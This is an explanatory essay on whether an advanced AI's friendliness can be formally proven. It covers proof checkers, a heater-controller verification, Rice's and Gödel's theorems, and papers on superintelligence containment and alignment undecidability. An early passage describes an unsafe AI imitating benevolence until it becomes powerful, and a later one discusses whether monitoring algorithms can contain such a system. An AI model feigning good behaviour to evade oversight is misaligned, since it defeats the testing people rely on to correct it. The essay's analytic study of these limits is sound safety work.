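# Can the friendliness of a powerful AI system be proven? Truth, provability and formal verification

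## What it would mean to prove an AI system friendly

Friendly artificial intelligence, or Friendly AI, is a hypothetical, highly capable AI system whose behaviour is good for people. According to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used it for systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including systems far above human ability. The definition concerns the system's outward behaviour and leaves its internal design open. Yudkowsky discussed a failure in which an AI sets out to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and turns the whole solar system into computing hardware in the process. That AI is clearly unfriendly, but many other cases are harder to judge, and turning the informal idea of friendliness into a precise statement is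 itself a large problem.

People want a proof of friendliness because testing is a weak safeguard. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful. Good behaviour in tests would then be poor evidence of friendliness, and the first real failure might be irreversible. A proof covers every situation that its assumptions allow, including those that no tester thought of.

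Many people attribute the phrase "provably Friendly AI", which grew out of this hope, to Yudkowsky, but his own Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) could not find those exact words in his writings (*Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, 2013). The nearest match was "provably correct Friendly AI", in a blog post of October 2008. When the AI researcher Ben Goertzel discussed the idea in *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (2010), Yudkowsky replied that the proof would be about processes inside the computer, not physical outcomes. It would show that the AI tries to maximise a certain goal function given its beliefs, and that it keeps this property as it modifies itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues compared this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Someone inspecting Deep Blue could not tell whether it would win,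 but might be able to tell that it searches for winning positions and not for losing ones. A later proposal, *Provably safe systems* (2023), is more ambitious about the physical world. It would have data-centre chips run only AI programs with a safety certificate, and DNA synthesis machines operate only with a proof of safety.

The 2001 definition concerns what an AI does to people, whereas the proof that Yudkowsky described in 2010 concerns what it tries to do. Goertzel called the two "physically Friendly" and "internally Friendly", and illustrated the difference with an extreme case: unknown aliens might destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ above 1000. An AI that intelligent would then bring disaster on everyone near it, even with a flawless proof of its good intentions. A well-intentioned AI could also harm people for more ordinary reasons, such as a false belief about the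 side effects of a drug.

### Formal systems, proofs and checkers

In everyday speech a proof is any convincing argument, but in logic it is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom (a statement accepted at the outset) or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule of inference. A formal system is a particular choice of axioms and rules, precise enough for a computer to check any proof in it. A statement is provable in a formal system T if some proof in T ends with it. Provability therefore depends on the system, and a statement that is provable in one system may not be provable in another with fewer axioms.

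A recent example of T comes from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026. The proof is written in Lean, a language for proofs that computers check. Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof's main theorems depend on three standard axioms. One makes equivalent statements equal, one lets mathematicians pick an element from any non-empty collection, and one lets them treat related objects as a single object. Together with Lean's rules of inference, these axioms make up a T in which the Riemann hypothesis is provable.

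A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a written proof follows the rules. It does not have to find the proof or understand the subject. Human readers are less reliable. MIRI cites a 2007 digital signature scheme whose four-page security proof contained an error that its readers missed. Two years later, other researchers showed that the scheme was easy to break. In a 2005 comment that MIRI reprinted, Yudkowsky explained that formal proof is attractive for AI because a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, as long as the formal system is consistent.

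A formal system T is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, and Con(T) is the statement that T is consistent. In ordinary logic a single contradiction makes every statement provable, so an inconsistent T would prove both that an AI is friendly and that it is not. T is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency, because a consistent system can still prove false statements.

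Checkers can be sound or unsound too. According to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), Lean relies on a small trusted program, the kernel, to check every proof, and powerful AI models contributed to a short spike in bugs discovered in the kernel and other checkers during 2026. Breitner responded with con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee is relative to set theory, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so a determined doubter can still question set theory.

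### Truth and provability

Truth, unlike provability, does not depend on the choice of T. In 1742 Christian Goldbach suggested in a letter to Leonhard Euler that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 20 is 7 + 13. The conjecture was still open in September 2026, when *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reported progress on a weaker version. Either some even number breaks the pattern or none does. If none does, the conjecture is already true, even if nobody ever proves it.

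"There is no proof" can describe different situations. A proof in T may exist that nobody has found, the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to write out, or the statement may be true but have no proof in T. Kurt Gödel's theorems show that the last case occurs in any consistent system with checkable axioms and enough arithmetic.

A long run of confirmed cases does not prove a general claim. Mathematicians use a function, li(x), to estimate how many primes there are up to x. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes* explains that the estimate never falls below the true count up to 10<sup>19</sup>, but has been proven to do so near 1.4 × 10<sup>316</sup>. Similarly, an engineer who has tested an AI system in a billion situations has not proven that it will be friendly in every other situation.

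Mathematicians can often prove a weaker claim instead, or prove the original claim from extra assumptions. In the September result, the AI model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker claim, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Primes qualify, with one factor each, but so do 8 (2 × 2 × 2) and 12 (2 × 2 × 3), so 8 + 12 is an acceptable way to make 20. In 2024 the mathematician Alexander Mangerel had proved this only for sufficiently large even numbers, and only by assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who tries to prove an AI system safe will likewise be tempted to settle for a weaker property or to add an assumption that somebody then has to defend.

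### Verifying a heater controller

Formal verification applies proof to engineered systems. It needs a model, which is a mathematical description of the system, and a specification, which is a precise statement of the property to be proved. The verifier then proves that the model satisfies the specification.

Suppose a controller reads the temperature of a room once per step, say once a minute. It switches the heater on below 22 degrees and off at 22 degrees or above. The specification is that no reading ever exceeds 23 degrees. In the model, the room starts at 18 degrees, gains at most 1 degree per step while the heater is on, and gains nothing while the heater is off.

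The proof is by induction. It shows that the claim holds at the start, and that if it holds at any step, it also holds at the next. Let x(n) be the temperature at step n. At the start, x(0) = 18, which is below 23. Suppose that x(n) is at most 23. There are two cases.

- If x(n) is below 22, the heater is on, so x(n+1) is at most x(n) + 1, which is below 23.
- If x(n) is between 22 and 23, the heater is off, so x(n+1) is at most x(n), which is at most 23.

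Either way, the next reading is at most 23, and so is every later reading. These few lines cover runs of any length and every pattern of heating and cooling that the model permits, which no amount of testing could do.

The proof also assumed that the sensor reads the true temperature, that the switch works at once, and that nothing else, such as a sunny window or a second heater, heats the room. Radiators stay hot for a while after someone turns them off, and this alone can make the result fail. A room at 22.9 degrees that gains another half degree from a cooling radiator reaches 23.4. The induction is still correct, but the model does not fit the room. The assumptions about how the room warms and cools are a very small world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings used to predict the effects of its actions. An AI system that acts in the open world would need a vastly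 larger one.

The proof also did not establish whether 23 degrees is the right limit. That limit was a choice about what is good for the people in the room, made before any mathematics.

### Safety and liveness properties

A controller that never switches the heater on would satisfy the same specification, but the people in the room would freeze. The limit of 23 degrees is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Any violation shows up after finitely many steps. Here, one reading of 23.4 degrees in the log would be enough. Goldbach's conjecture has the same form, since a single even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes would refute it. A computer could confirm such an exception by trying every possible pair of primes.

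A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a room at 15 degrees eventually reaching 18. No finite log can violate this requirement, because the room might always warm up later. Proving it also takes different assumptions, because the heater model limits how fast the room can warm but does not guarantee that it warms at all. With the added assumption that the room gains at least 0.1 degrees per step while the heater is on, it must reach 18 degrees within 30 steps. Adding that deadline to the specification turns the requirement into a safety property, because a log of 30 readings below 18 degrees violates it.

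Yudkowsky writes that Friendly AI should produce "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions", so it must benefit people as well as avoid harming them. An AI that does nothing satisfies many safety properties but benefits nobody. Proving that an AI avoids every harm on a list therefore doesn't prove that it is friendly, even if the list is complete.

### Three claims under one name

People who speak of proving an AI friendly may have any of three claims in mind.

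In the most direct reading, the designers prove that the system is friendly before they run it, as in the heater proof. They write the model and the specification, and they have to understand the system well enough to reason about everything it might do.

A second reading concerns an AI that changes itself, and proves to itself before each change that the change will keep it friendly. The modified system is usually called a successor, as is any new system that the AI builds or approves. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that proof matters most at this point. An AI whose tactic fails can update its picture of the world and try again, but during self-modification it may need to make a million code changes in a row without a single catastrophic one. If each change carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all million safely would be only about 37%.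 Risk doesn't build up this way over the steps of a formal proof, because later steps are no less reliable than earlier ones.

A proof that an AI system will keep its goals as it improves itself would not show that the original system was friendly. Goertzel made this point in *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), which treats preserving a goal system through self-improvement as a separate problem from what the goals are. An AI with a harmful goal could correctly prove that each successor will pursue that goal as faithfully as it does.

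The remaining claim is that the system gives people a proof that they can check. They then need not trust the proof's author, even if the author is far more capable than they are. For example, the Lean and Mathlib communities took about a day to certify Alpöge's AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is 17 million lines long. They followed four criteria from a blog post of the same month, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly that statement, and several checkers accepted the proof. The checkers worked on an inert export, so any malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

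People can rely on a machine-checked proof that none of them has read, provided they understand the statement it proves. Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, already contains such a statement for the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has a comparable statement of friendliness. An AI that supplied both the statement and the proof would be asking people to trust that the statement captures friendliness, which a proof checker cannot verify.

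### How truth and provability separate

A system can be safe even if T contains no proof that it is. In the heater example, suppose T lacks the axiom that the room gains at most 1 degree per step. The limit can then no longer be proved, because the other axioms also fit a room that warms by 5 degrees at a time, but the actual room is as safe as before. Restoring the axiom fixes this case, but by Gödel's theorems no workable list of axioms can prove the safety of every safe system. Friendliness is also undecidable, because by Rice's theorem no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property. A law that allowed only provably safe systems to run would exclude some safe ones.

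A correct proof can also coexist with a dangerous machine. If T is sound, the proved statement is true, so the fault must lie in how well that statement matches what people care about. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately creates such a mismatch using Goldbach's conjecture. The real conjecture requires two primes that add up exactly to the even number. The altered version subtracts the even number from the sum of the primes and accepts a result of 0, but its subtraction turns every negative result into 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore pass for every even number from 6 upwards. For 20, for example, 6 minus 20 comes out as 0. In an audit of 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 was the right answer for only one. All six checks by proof kernels still succeeded, correctly, because the altered statement is true even though it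 is not Goldbach's conjecture.

Mismatches also arise where nobody means to mislead. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, and in around 38 cases the code did not state the main theorem of the paper it accompanied, according to a count from the Xena post quoted by the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026). OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed the checker could easily have concluded that the main theorem had been verified.

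A mismatch is more serious when the system is physical and faces an adversary. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could break a certain encryption system only by factoring a very large number, which experts believe to be infeasible. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. Rabin's theorem was correct, but its formal account of the attacker left out this trick. MIRI compared this to Friendly AI and judged specification to be much harder there than in cryptography, because a specification of friendliness depends on answers to philosophical questions, which people are notoriously bad at settling.

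## Why no general test for friendliness exists

Suppose people had solved the specification problem and agreed on exactly which actions of an AI system are harmful. A regulator might then want a general test, meaning a program that takes the code of any AI system and reports, always correctly and in finite time, whether the system will ever take a harmful action. No such program can exist, however simple the definition of harm is. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation.

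### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns semantic properties of programs, which depend only on what a program outputs for each input. Never outputting the word *fire* is a semantic property, but having fewer than 1,000 lines is not, because two programs with identical behaviour can differ in length. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has the property.

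The proof rests on an older result about the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm solves this problem for every program and input, using an idealised computer with unlimited memory, now called a Turing machine. If such an algorithm H existed, a programmer could use it to build a program D that takes the code of any program p and uses H to determine whether p stops when given its own code. D then does the opposite, running forever if p stops and stopping if p runs forever. When D receives its own code, p is D itself, so D runs forever if it stops and stops if it runs forever. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

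Take the property "never outputs a harmful action". A program that outputs nothing has this property. Let B be a program that lacks it, such as one that orders a hospital pump to deliver a lethal dose. Given any machine M and input i, a programmer can build a program P that works in two stages.

1. P simulates M on i, step by step, and sends nothing to the outside world while it does so.
2. If the simulation ends, P behaves exactly like B.

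The program P simulates a program M on input i and does harm only if the simulation finishes. P is therefore safe exactly when M never halts on i. Building P takes only a few lines of code around M, and the programmer does not need to know whether M halts. Anyone with a general safety test could solve the halting problem by testing P. No algorithm can solve that problem, so there is no general safety test.

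The argument assumes only that some program causes harm and that a program that stays silent forever does not, so a better definition of harm would not help. Friendliness also includes benefiting people, which a silent program does not do. For this property, the programmer replaces B with a program known to benefit people, and P then benefits people exactly when M halts. A test for this property would therefore also solve the halting problem. One of these two constructions works for every non-trivial semantic property, depending on whether a program that runs forever in silence has the property.

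A more intelligent tester would face the same limit. Fox (2024) argued in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that, as far as current physics indicates, no physical device, including a quantum computer, can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. Better hardware makes some computations much faster but does not make an undecidable question decidable.

### Harm can be confirmed, but safety cannot

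A tester who runs a harmful program for long enough will see the harm. If the program accepts many possible inputs, the tester can run one step on the first input, then two steps on each of the first two, then three steps on each of the first three, and so on. This eventually reaches every step of every run, so it exposes every harmful program. But it never confirms that a safe program is safe, because the next step might do harm even after a billion harmless ones.

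No method can fill this gap for every safe program. Suppose a procedure eventually confirmed every safe program and never confirmed a harmful one. A regulator could run it alongside the search for harm, and one of the two would always finish. Together they would form a general test, which is impossible. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem of this kind for gatekeeping AI agents.

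Deciding whether even a short program is safe can be difficult. One such program checks whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, and outputs a harmful action if it finds one that is not. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. A general safety test could therefore settle the conjecture, along with any other conjecture whose counterexamples a computer can recognise.

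Some liveness properties are even harder to test. One example is that a system eventually answers every question anyone could ask. Running the system cannot refute this, because a missing answer might still come, and cannot confirm it, because there is always another question to ask.

### Applications to AI

The best-known application to AI concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could let such a system act only when its actions would harm nobody. In their notation, R is the system's program and D is the state of the world it receives as input. A function Harm(R, D) would report whether running R on D harms humans, and Control(R, D) would block the run if it does.

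To show that Harm cannot be computed, they defined a program that, like the two-stage program P, runs any machine T on any input I and then carries out a harmful procedure. To extend the result from harm to containment, they also had to assume that a superintelligence can simulate every possible program and that its programming language includes at least one harmful operation. They concluded that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

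The claim became more modest over time. The preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), called containment impossible in principle. The 2021 version called only *total* containment impossible, and added that approximate methods might bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, though never to zero. In the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, co-author Iyad Rahwan said that the result makes "the containment algorithm unusable". That is true only of an algorithm that must give the right answer in every case. A checker that refuses any request it cannot prove safe within an hour is usable, although it will refuse some safe requests.

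A second application concerns alignment, the question of whether an AI system does what its designers intend. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) assumed that the designers had already done the hard work of specifying which outputs are acceptable, in the form of a judge function J. This function takes an input i and the AI's output o, and returns True if the output is acceptable. An AI is aligned if J returns True for every input and the output the AI gives.

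Suppose a verifier V could take the code of any AI, along with the code of J, and always report correctly whether the AI is aligned. Melo and colleagues constructed an AI for which V fails. This AI contains a copy of V and has access to its own code, which is possible because a program can be written to reproduce its own text. The AI first runs V on itself.

- If V reports "aligned", the AI gives an output that J rejects for at least one input.
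- If V reports "misaligned", the AI gives an output that J accepts for every input.

V is wrong either way. The construction is the same as Turing's program D, with the judge's approval in place of halting.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025) is an expanded version of the paper, published in the journal *Scientific Reports*. Both versions also contain a proof based on the halting problem, in which a program that never halts counts as misaligned because the judge never receives an output to approve. The same program would count as safe if the property were defined as "never outputs a harmful action", but the property is undecidable under either definition.

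Melo and colleagues recommended building AI systems from components with proven properties instead of testing arbitrary systems afterwards. They did not conclude that aligned AI is impossible, and in 2025 they presented their result as support for the programme of *Provably safe systems*.

### Does a time limit avoid the theorem?

Fox objected that Alfonseca and colleagues had applied Rice's theorem too widely, since the theorem covers only semantic properties. An autonomous bus full of schoolchildren might have one second to choose between three dangerous paths. A program that takes a minute to find the best path is useless, even if it gives the same output as a faster one. If moral behaviour requires speed, it is not a purely semantic property. Security can also depend on more than the output. A program might write a secret into memory and erase it before replying, and an observer with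 access to the memory could read it in the meantime. Fox concluded that the decidability of such properties remains open.

Fox is right that Rice's theorem does not directly cover them, but a small change to P brings the problem back. Given a question of n characters, the new P simulates M on i for n steps and then replies. The reply is harmful if M halted within that time, and "no comment" otherwise. This program answers every question promptly, and it is safe exactly when M never halts on i. A general test for "prompt and harmless" would therefore also solve the halting problem.

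The same program shows that the title of the 2025 paper by Melo and colleagues is an overstatement. P always halts, yet no algorithm can determine the safety of every program of this kind. Alignment becomes decidable if the length of the input is also limited, as it is in the paper's main example, a neural network. If the input has L bits, there are only 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs, and a tester could in principle try them all.

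### No test for all programs, but a proof for some

Melo and colleagues argue that every proposed verifier misjudges some program. The program is different for each verifier because it contains a copy of that verifier. The argument does not show that every verifier misjudges the same program.

Undecidability is not a feature of a single program. For any one AI system, either a trivial algorithm that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "harmful" gives the right answer. The difficulty is knowing which, and that requires a proof about the particular system.

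*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made a similar point after news reports had treated the containment paper as a refutation of safe AI. It gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Its behaviour is easy to predict, although no algorithm can predict the behaviour of every program. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

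Sometimes a proof for an individual case takes a long time to find. Suppose the earlier program searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis instead of Goldbach's conjecture, and does harm if it finds one. Nobody had a proof that this program was safe before November 2026, when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis. That proof shows that the program will never find a counterexample, so it is safe.

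Alfonseca and colleagues supported the same conclusion with a comparison to busy beavers. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes the most symbols before halting of any halting machine with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can recognise every busy beaver. In 2021 the five-state case was still open, because about 40 machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, but the general problem is still undecidable.

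### Systems that can run any program

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection that designers can restrict themselves to programs they understand. They replied that formal verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling. A superintelligence, they argued, must handle problems like epidemics and climate change, with the state of the world as its input. They did not prove that this makes verification impossible. CSER answered that even an AI that surpasses people at every routine human task would not need to run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

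Even a system that runs arbitrary programs can have provable properties. Consider a machine that simulates any program it receives and whose only output is the number of steps simulated so far. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the count will ever stop, but it is easy to prove that the machine never outputs anything but numbers. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* infers from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways. This inference does not rule out a proof of safety, because some questions about a system can be undecidable while others have simple answers, as with the step-counting machine.

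The AI researcher Mark Waser and Yudkowsky disagreed about Rice's theorem. Waser held that a system that learns without bound cannot have provable properties. Yudkowsky answered that designers can choose special cases, starting from the properties they need to prove and building only systems for which the proof succeeds.

Waser's position is too strong as a general claim. Suppose the heater controller gains a learning component that decides whether to heat the room whenever the temperature is below 22 degrees. The component may learn from unlimited data and run any program. If it produces no output in time, the heater stays off. The rule that switches the heater off at 22 degrees or above stays fixed. The earlier proof still works, so no reading will exceed 23 degrees, whatever the component learns. Below 22 degrees, the proof relies only on the fact that the room gains at most 1 degree per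 step.

Waser also reasonably asked for a specific argument. Being free to choose special cases does not show that any of them is both highly capable and friendly. In the heater, one fixed rule enforces the limit, and the learning component cannot override it. Nobody has found a comparable rule for friendliness. The same action can help one person and harm another, and the system may rewrite itself many times. A full answer to Waser would require a particular design, a specification and a proof. Anyone who thinks this can never be done also needs an argument specific to capable learning systems, because Rice's theorem does not provide one.

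### Real computers are finite

Turing's result depends on unlimited memory, which no real computer has. In *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, a post to the futurist mailing list SL4, Powell (2009) described how to solve the halting problem for a finite machine. A memory of n bits has 2<sup>n</sup> possible states. If the machine receives no outside input and uses no randomness, each state determines the next. Such a machine must have repeated a state if it has run for more than 2<sup>n</sup> steps, so it is in a loop and will never halt.

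The same method tests for harm. If no harmful action has occurred by the time a state repeats, none ever will. When the machine receives outside input, the tester must follow every possible input from every reachable state. The number of states is still finite, so safety is decidable for finite machines.

In practice, checking every possible state of a computer's memory would take far too long. A memory of 100 bits has about 10<sup>30</sup> states, and a tester that checks a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to go through them. An ordinary laptop has more than 100 billion bits of memory.

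Powell was more optimistic, and suggested dividing a program into small functions and testing each one exhaustively. Powell estimated that a function using a few megabytes of memory would have few enough states to record on a large disk. But that estimate came from squaring the number of bits instead of raising 2 to that power, and the correct number of states is far too large to record on any disk. Dividing a program into parts is still a good idea, but the parts need proofs rather than exhaustive tests.

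Melo and colleagues argued that a form of the original problem remains in a finite world. The AI that defeats a verifier contains a copy of that verifier, so it needs at least as much memory. Every finite verifier, however large, is therefore too small for some AI systems. Melo and colleagues also argued that checking a computer takes a much larger computer. For a machine without outside input, this overstates the memory needed. If the machine has n bits of memory, the tester needs room for a copy of it and a counter of about n bits, or roughly twice the memory. The obstacle is the time it takes to count to 2<sup>n</sup>.

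A proof can cover every state without checking each one. If the heater controller stores the temperature as a 64-bit number, there are about 18 billion billion possible readings, but the induction covers them all with two cases, below 22 degrees and from 22 to 23 degrees. The length of a proof depends on how regular the system is, not directly on how many states it has. Real computers are finite, so their safety is decidable, but this is of little help in showing that a particular large system is safe.

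### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argued in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that finiteness does not solve the problem even in principle. The argument relies on a theorem about finite structures that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a set of memory cells, some of which are next to each other. First-order sentences describe structures with phrases such as "for every object" and "there is an object". Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure.

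The proof again uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, a logician can write a sentence describing a complete record of M's run, in which the time steps come in order, the first step has the correct starting state, each later step follows from the previous one by M's rules, and M halts at some step. If M halts, this record is a finite structure that satisfies the sentence; otherwise, no finite structure does. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. As with harm, a search will eventually find an exception if one exists, but no general method can confirm every case in which none exists.

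Gumbau Mezquita used this to argue against Melo and colleagues. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that if AI were limited to finite machines that always halt, exhaustive search could decide whether any one machine is safe, but a guarantee for all possible finite hardware configurations would remain undecidable.

That concession covers most of what a developer needs. A developer with one design has one structure to check if it runs on one type of hardware, and ten thousand if it runs on ten thousand types. Even the list of all configurations with at most a trillion components is finite. Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies only when there is no upper limit on size.

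Even without a limit, the theorem rules out a method for all sentences, but not a proof of a particular one. For example, a short induction on length proves that every finite queue with at least one person in it, however long, has someone at the front. The heater proof also extends easily to a building with any number of rooms, provided that each room has its own controller and satisfies the same assumptions about warming.

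Gumbau Mezquita argued that the guarantee must be unlimited because a self-modifying AI might turn itself into any finite configuration. But designers may be able to limit which modifications the system can make, and a proof would then need to cover only those. The paper also contains a separate theorem about self-modification, which Gumbau Mezquita describes as an application of Rice's theorem. It therefore also concerns a whole class of systems and leaves open what people can prove about a particular one.

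The paper's point about computing resources is harder to answer. Even for a single finite structure, checking a property can be PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. The paper compares this with chess, which is finite but has about 10<sup>44</sup> positions, too many for anyone to search. But a hard worst case does not make every case hard. For example, chess players know how to force a win with a king and rook against a lone king from almost any position, and they can prove that the method works without searching the rest of the game.

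## Safe systems that given axioms cannot prove safe

Rice's theorem does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe. For some safe programs, whether such a proof exists depends on the axioms. A formal system T may contain no proof that a program is safe, even if it is. This follows from two theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, a formal system is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no consistent system with checkable axioms and a certain amount of arithmetic is complete. By the second, such a system cannot prove its own consistency. So if T is such a system, then Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, is true but T does not prove it.

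Arithmetic matters because whole numbers can encode programs and proofs, much as a computer stores any text as a number. A system with enough arithmetic can therefore express claims such as "this program never halts" and "no proof in T ends in a contradiction". It can also prove what happens in any finite run of a program, with a proof that follows the run step by step.

*godel second incompleteness theorem by turing machines* gives a short proof of the theorems using a program M. M takes the code of any program X and searches the proofs of T one by one for a proof that X never halts when given its own code. If M finds one, it halts. M is then given its own code.

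- Suppose T proves that M never halts on its own code. M eventually finds this proof and halts. T can then also prove that M halts, by writing out the run, so T is inconsistent.
- A consistent T therefore contains no such proof, and M searches forever.

If T is consistent, the statement "M never halts on its own code" is thus true but not provable in T. If T is also sound, it does not prove the negation either, because the negation is false. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C*-algebras* (2018) describes a standard version of the theorem that needs only ω-consistency, which is stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different statement for which consistency is enough.

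Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems* that the second theorem follows when the same reasoning takes place inside T. T can prove that if T is consistent, M never halts on its own code. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove that M never halts on its own code, which a consistent T cannot do.

### A program that searches for contradictions

Let Q be a program that controls a hospital pump. Q lists the proofs of T one after another and checks the last line of each. If it ever finds a proof of 0 = 1, it orders the pump to deliver a lethal dose. Otherwise it only goes on to the next proof.

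Q is safe exactly when T is consistent, and T can prove this equivalence. If T also proved that Q is safe, it would prove Con(T), which the second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent T. So if T is consistent, Q is safe but T cannot prove it. The system T + Con(T), which adds Con(T) as an axiom, proves that Q is safe in a couple of lines.

A consistent system can even prove, wrongly, that Q is dangerous. If we add the false axiom "T is inconsistent" to a consistent T, the new system is still consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a proof of Con(T) in T. Yet the new system proves that Q will deliver the lethal dose after some number of steps. Q does not deliver the dose at any actual step, and the system never proves of any particular number that the dose comes at that step.

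A consistent T with enough arithmetic, however, never proves a harmful program safe, even if some of its other theorems are false. Suppose T proved a program safe, and the program did harm at step 5,000. Writing out the 5,000 steps would give a proof in T that the harm occurs, so T would be inconsistent.

Liveness properties lack this protection. Suppose a program searches T for a contradiction and releases a medicine when it finds one. The system with the false axiom proves that the program will eventually release the medicine, but it never does. Relying on a proof that an AI system will eventually do good therefore requires more trust in the axioms than relying on a proof that it will never do a particular harm.

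### Every sound system misses some safe program

Q was built around one particular T, but every sound T with checkable axioms fails to prove some safe program safe. If such a T proved every safe program safe, listing its proofs would eventually confirm every safe program and never a harmful one. Rice's theorem rules out any procedure that does both.

There are infinitely many safe programs that T cannot prove safe. If there were only finitely many, someone could add an axiom for each one stating that it is safe. All these axioms would be true, so the enlarged system would be sound and would prove every safe program safe, which is impossible.

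If somebody showed that T can neither prove nor refute the claim that a certain AI system never does a particular harm, it would follow that the system never does it. If the system ever did the harm, writing out the run would give a refutation in T. Any proof that T leaves the claim undecided has to use some assumption beyond T, such as Con(T), because otherwise T itself would prove the system safe.

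This reasoning again fails for liveness properties. A sound T cannot prove or disprove that the medicine program will ever release its medicine, and the program never does.

### Small machines that set theory cannot settle

Most mathematicians work in a system at least roughly equivalent to Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC). Someone could actually write a version of Q that searches ZFC for contradictions, and researchers have competed to make such programs small, measuring size by the number of states of a Turing machine. A state works like a numbered line in a list of instructions. Together with the symbol the machine is reading, it determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next.

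*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016), by Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson, gave the first explicit example of a machine that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove runs forever. It has 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records the main steps by which that number has since fallen.

| States | Date | Discoverer |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
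| 1,919 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The recent machines are also better verified than the early ones. The 7,910-state machine relies on a result of the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof, while the last three come with computer-checked proofs. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids*, Glazer verified in Peano arithmetic that the 215-state machine halts exactly when ZFC is inconsistent. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is far weaker than ZFC.

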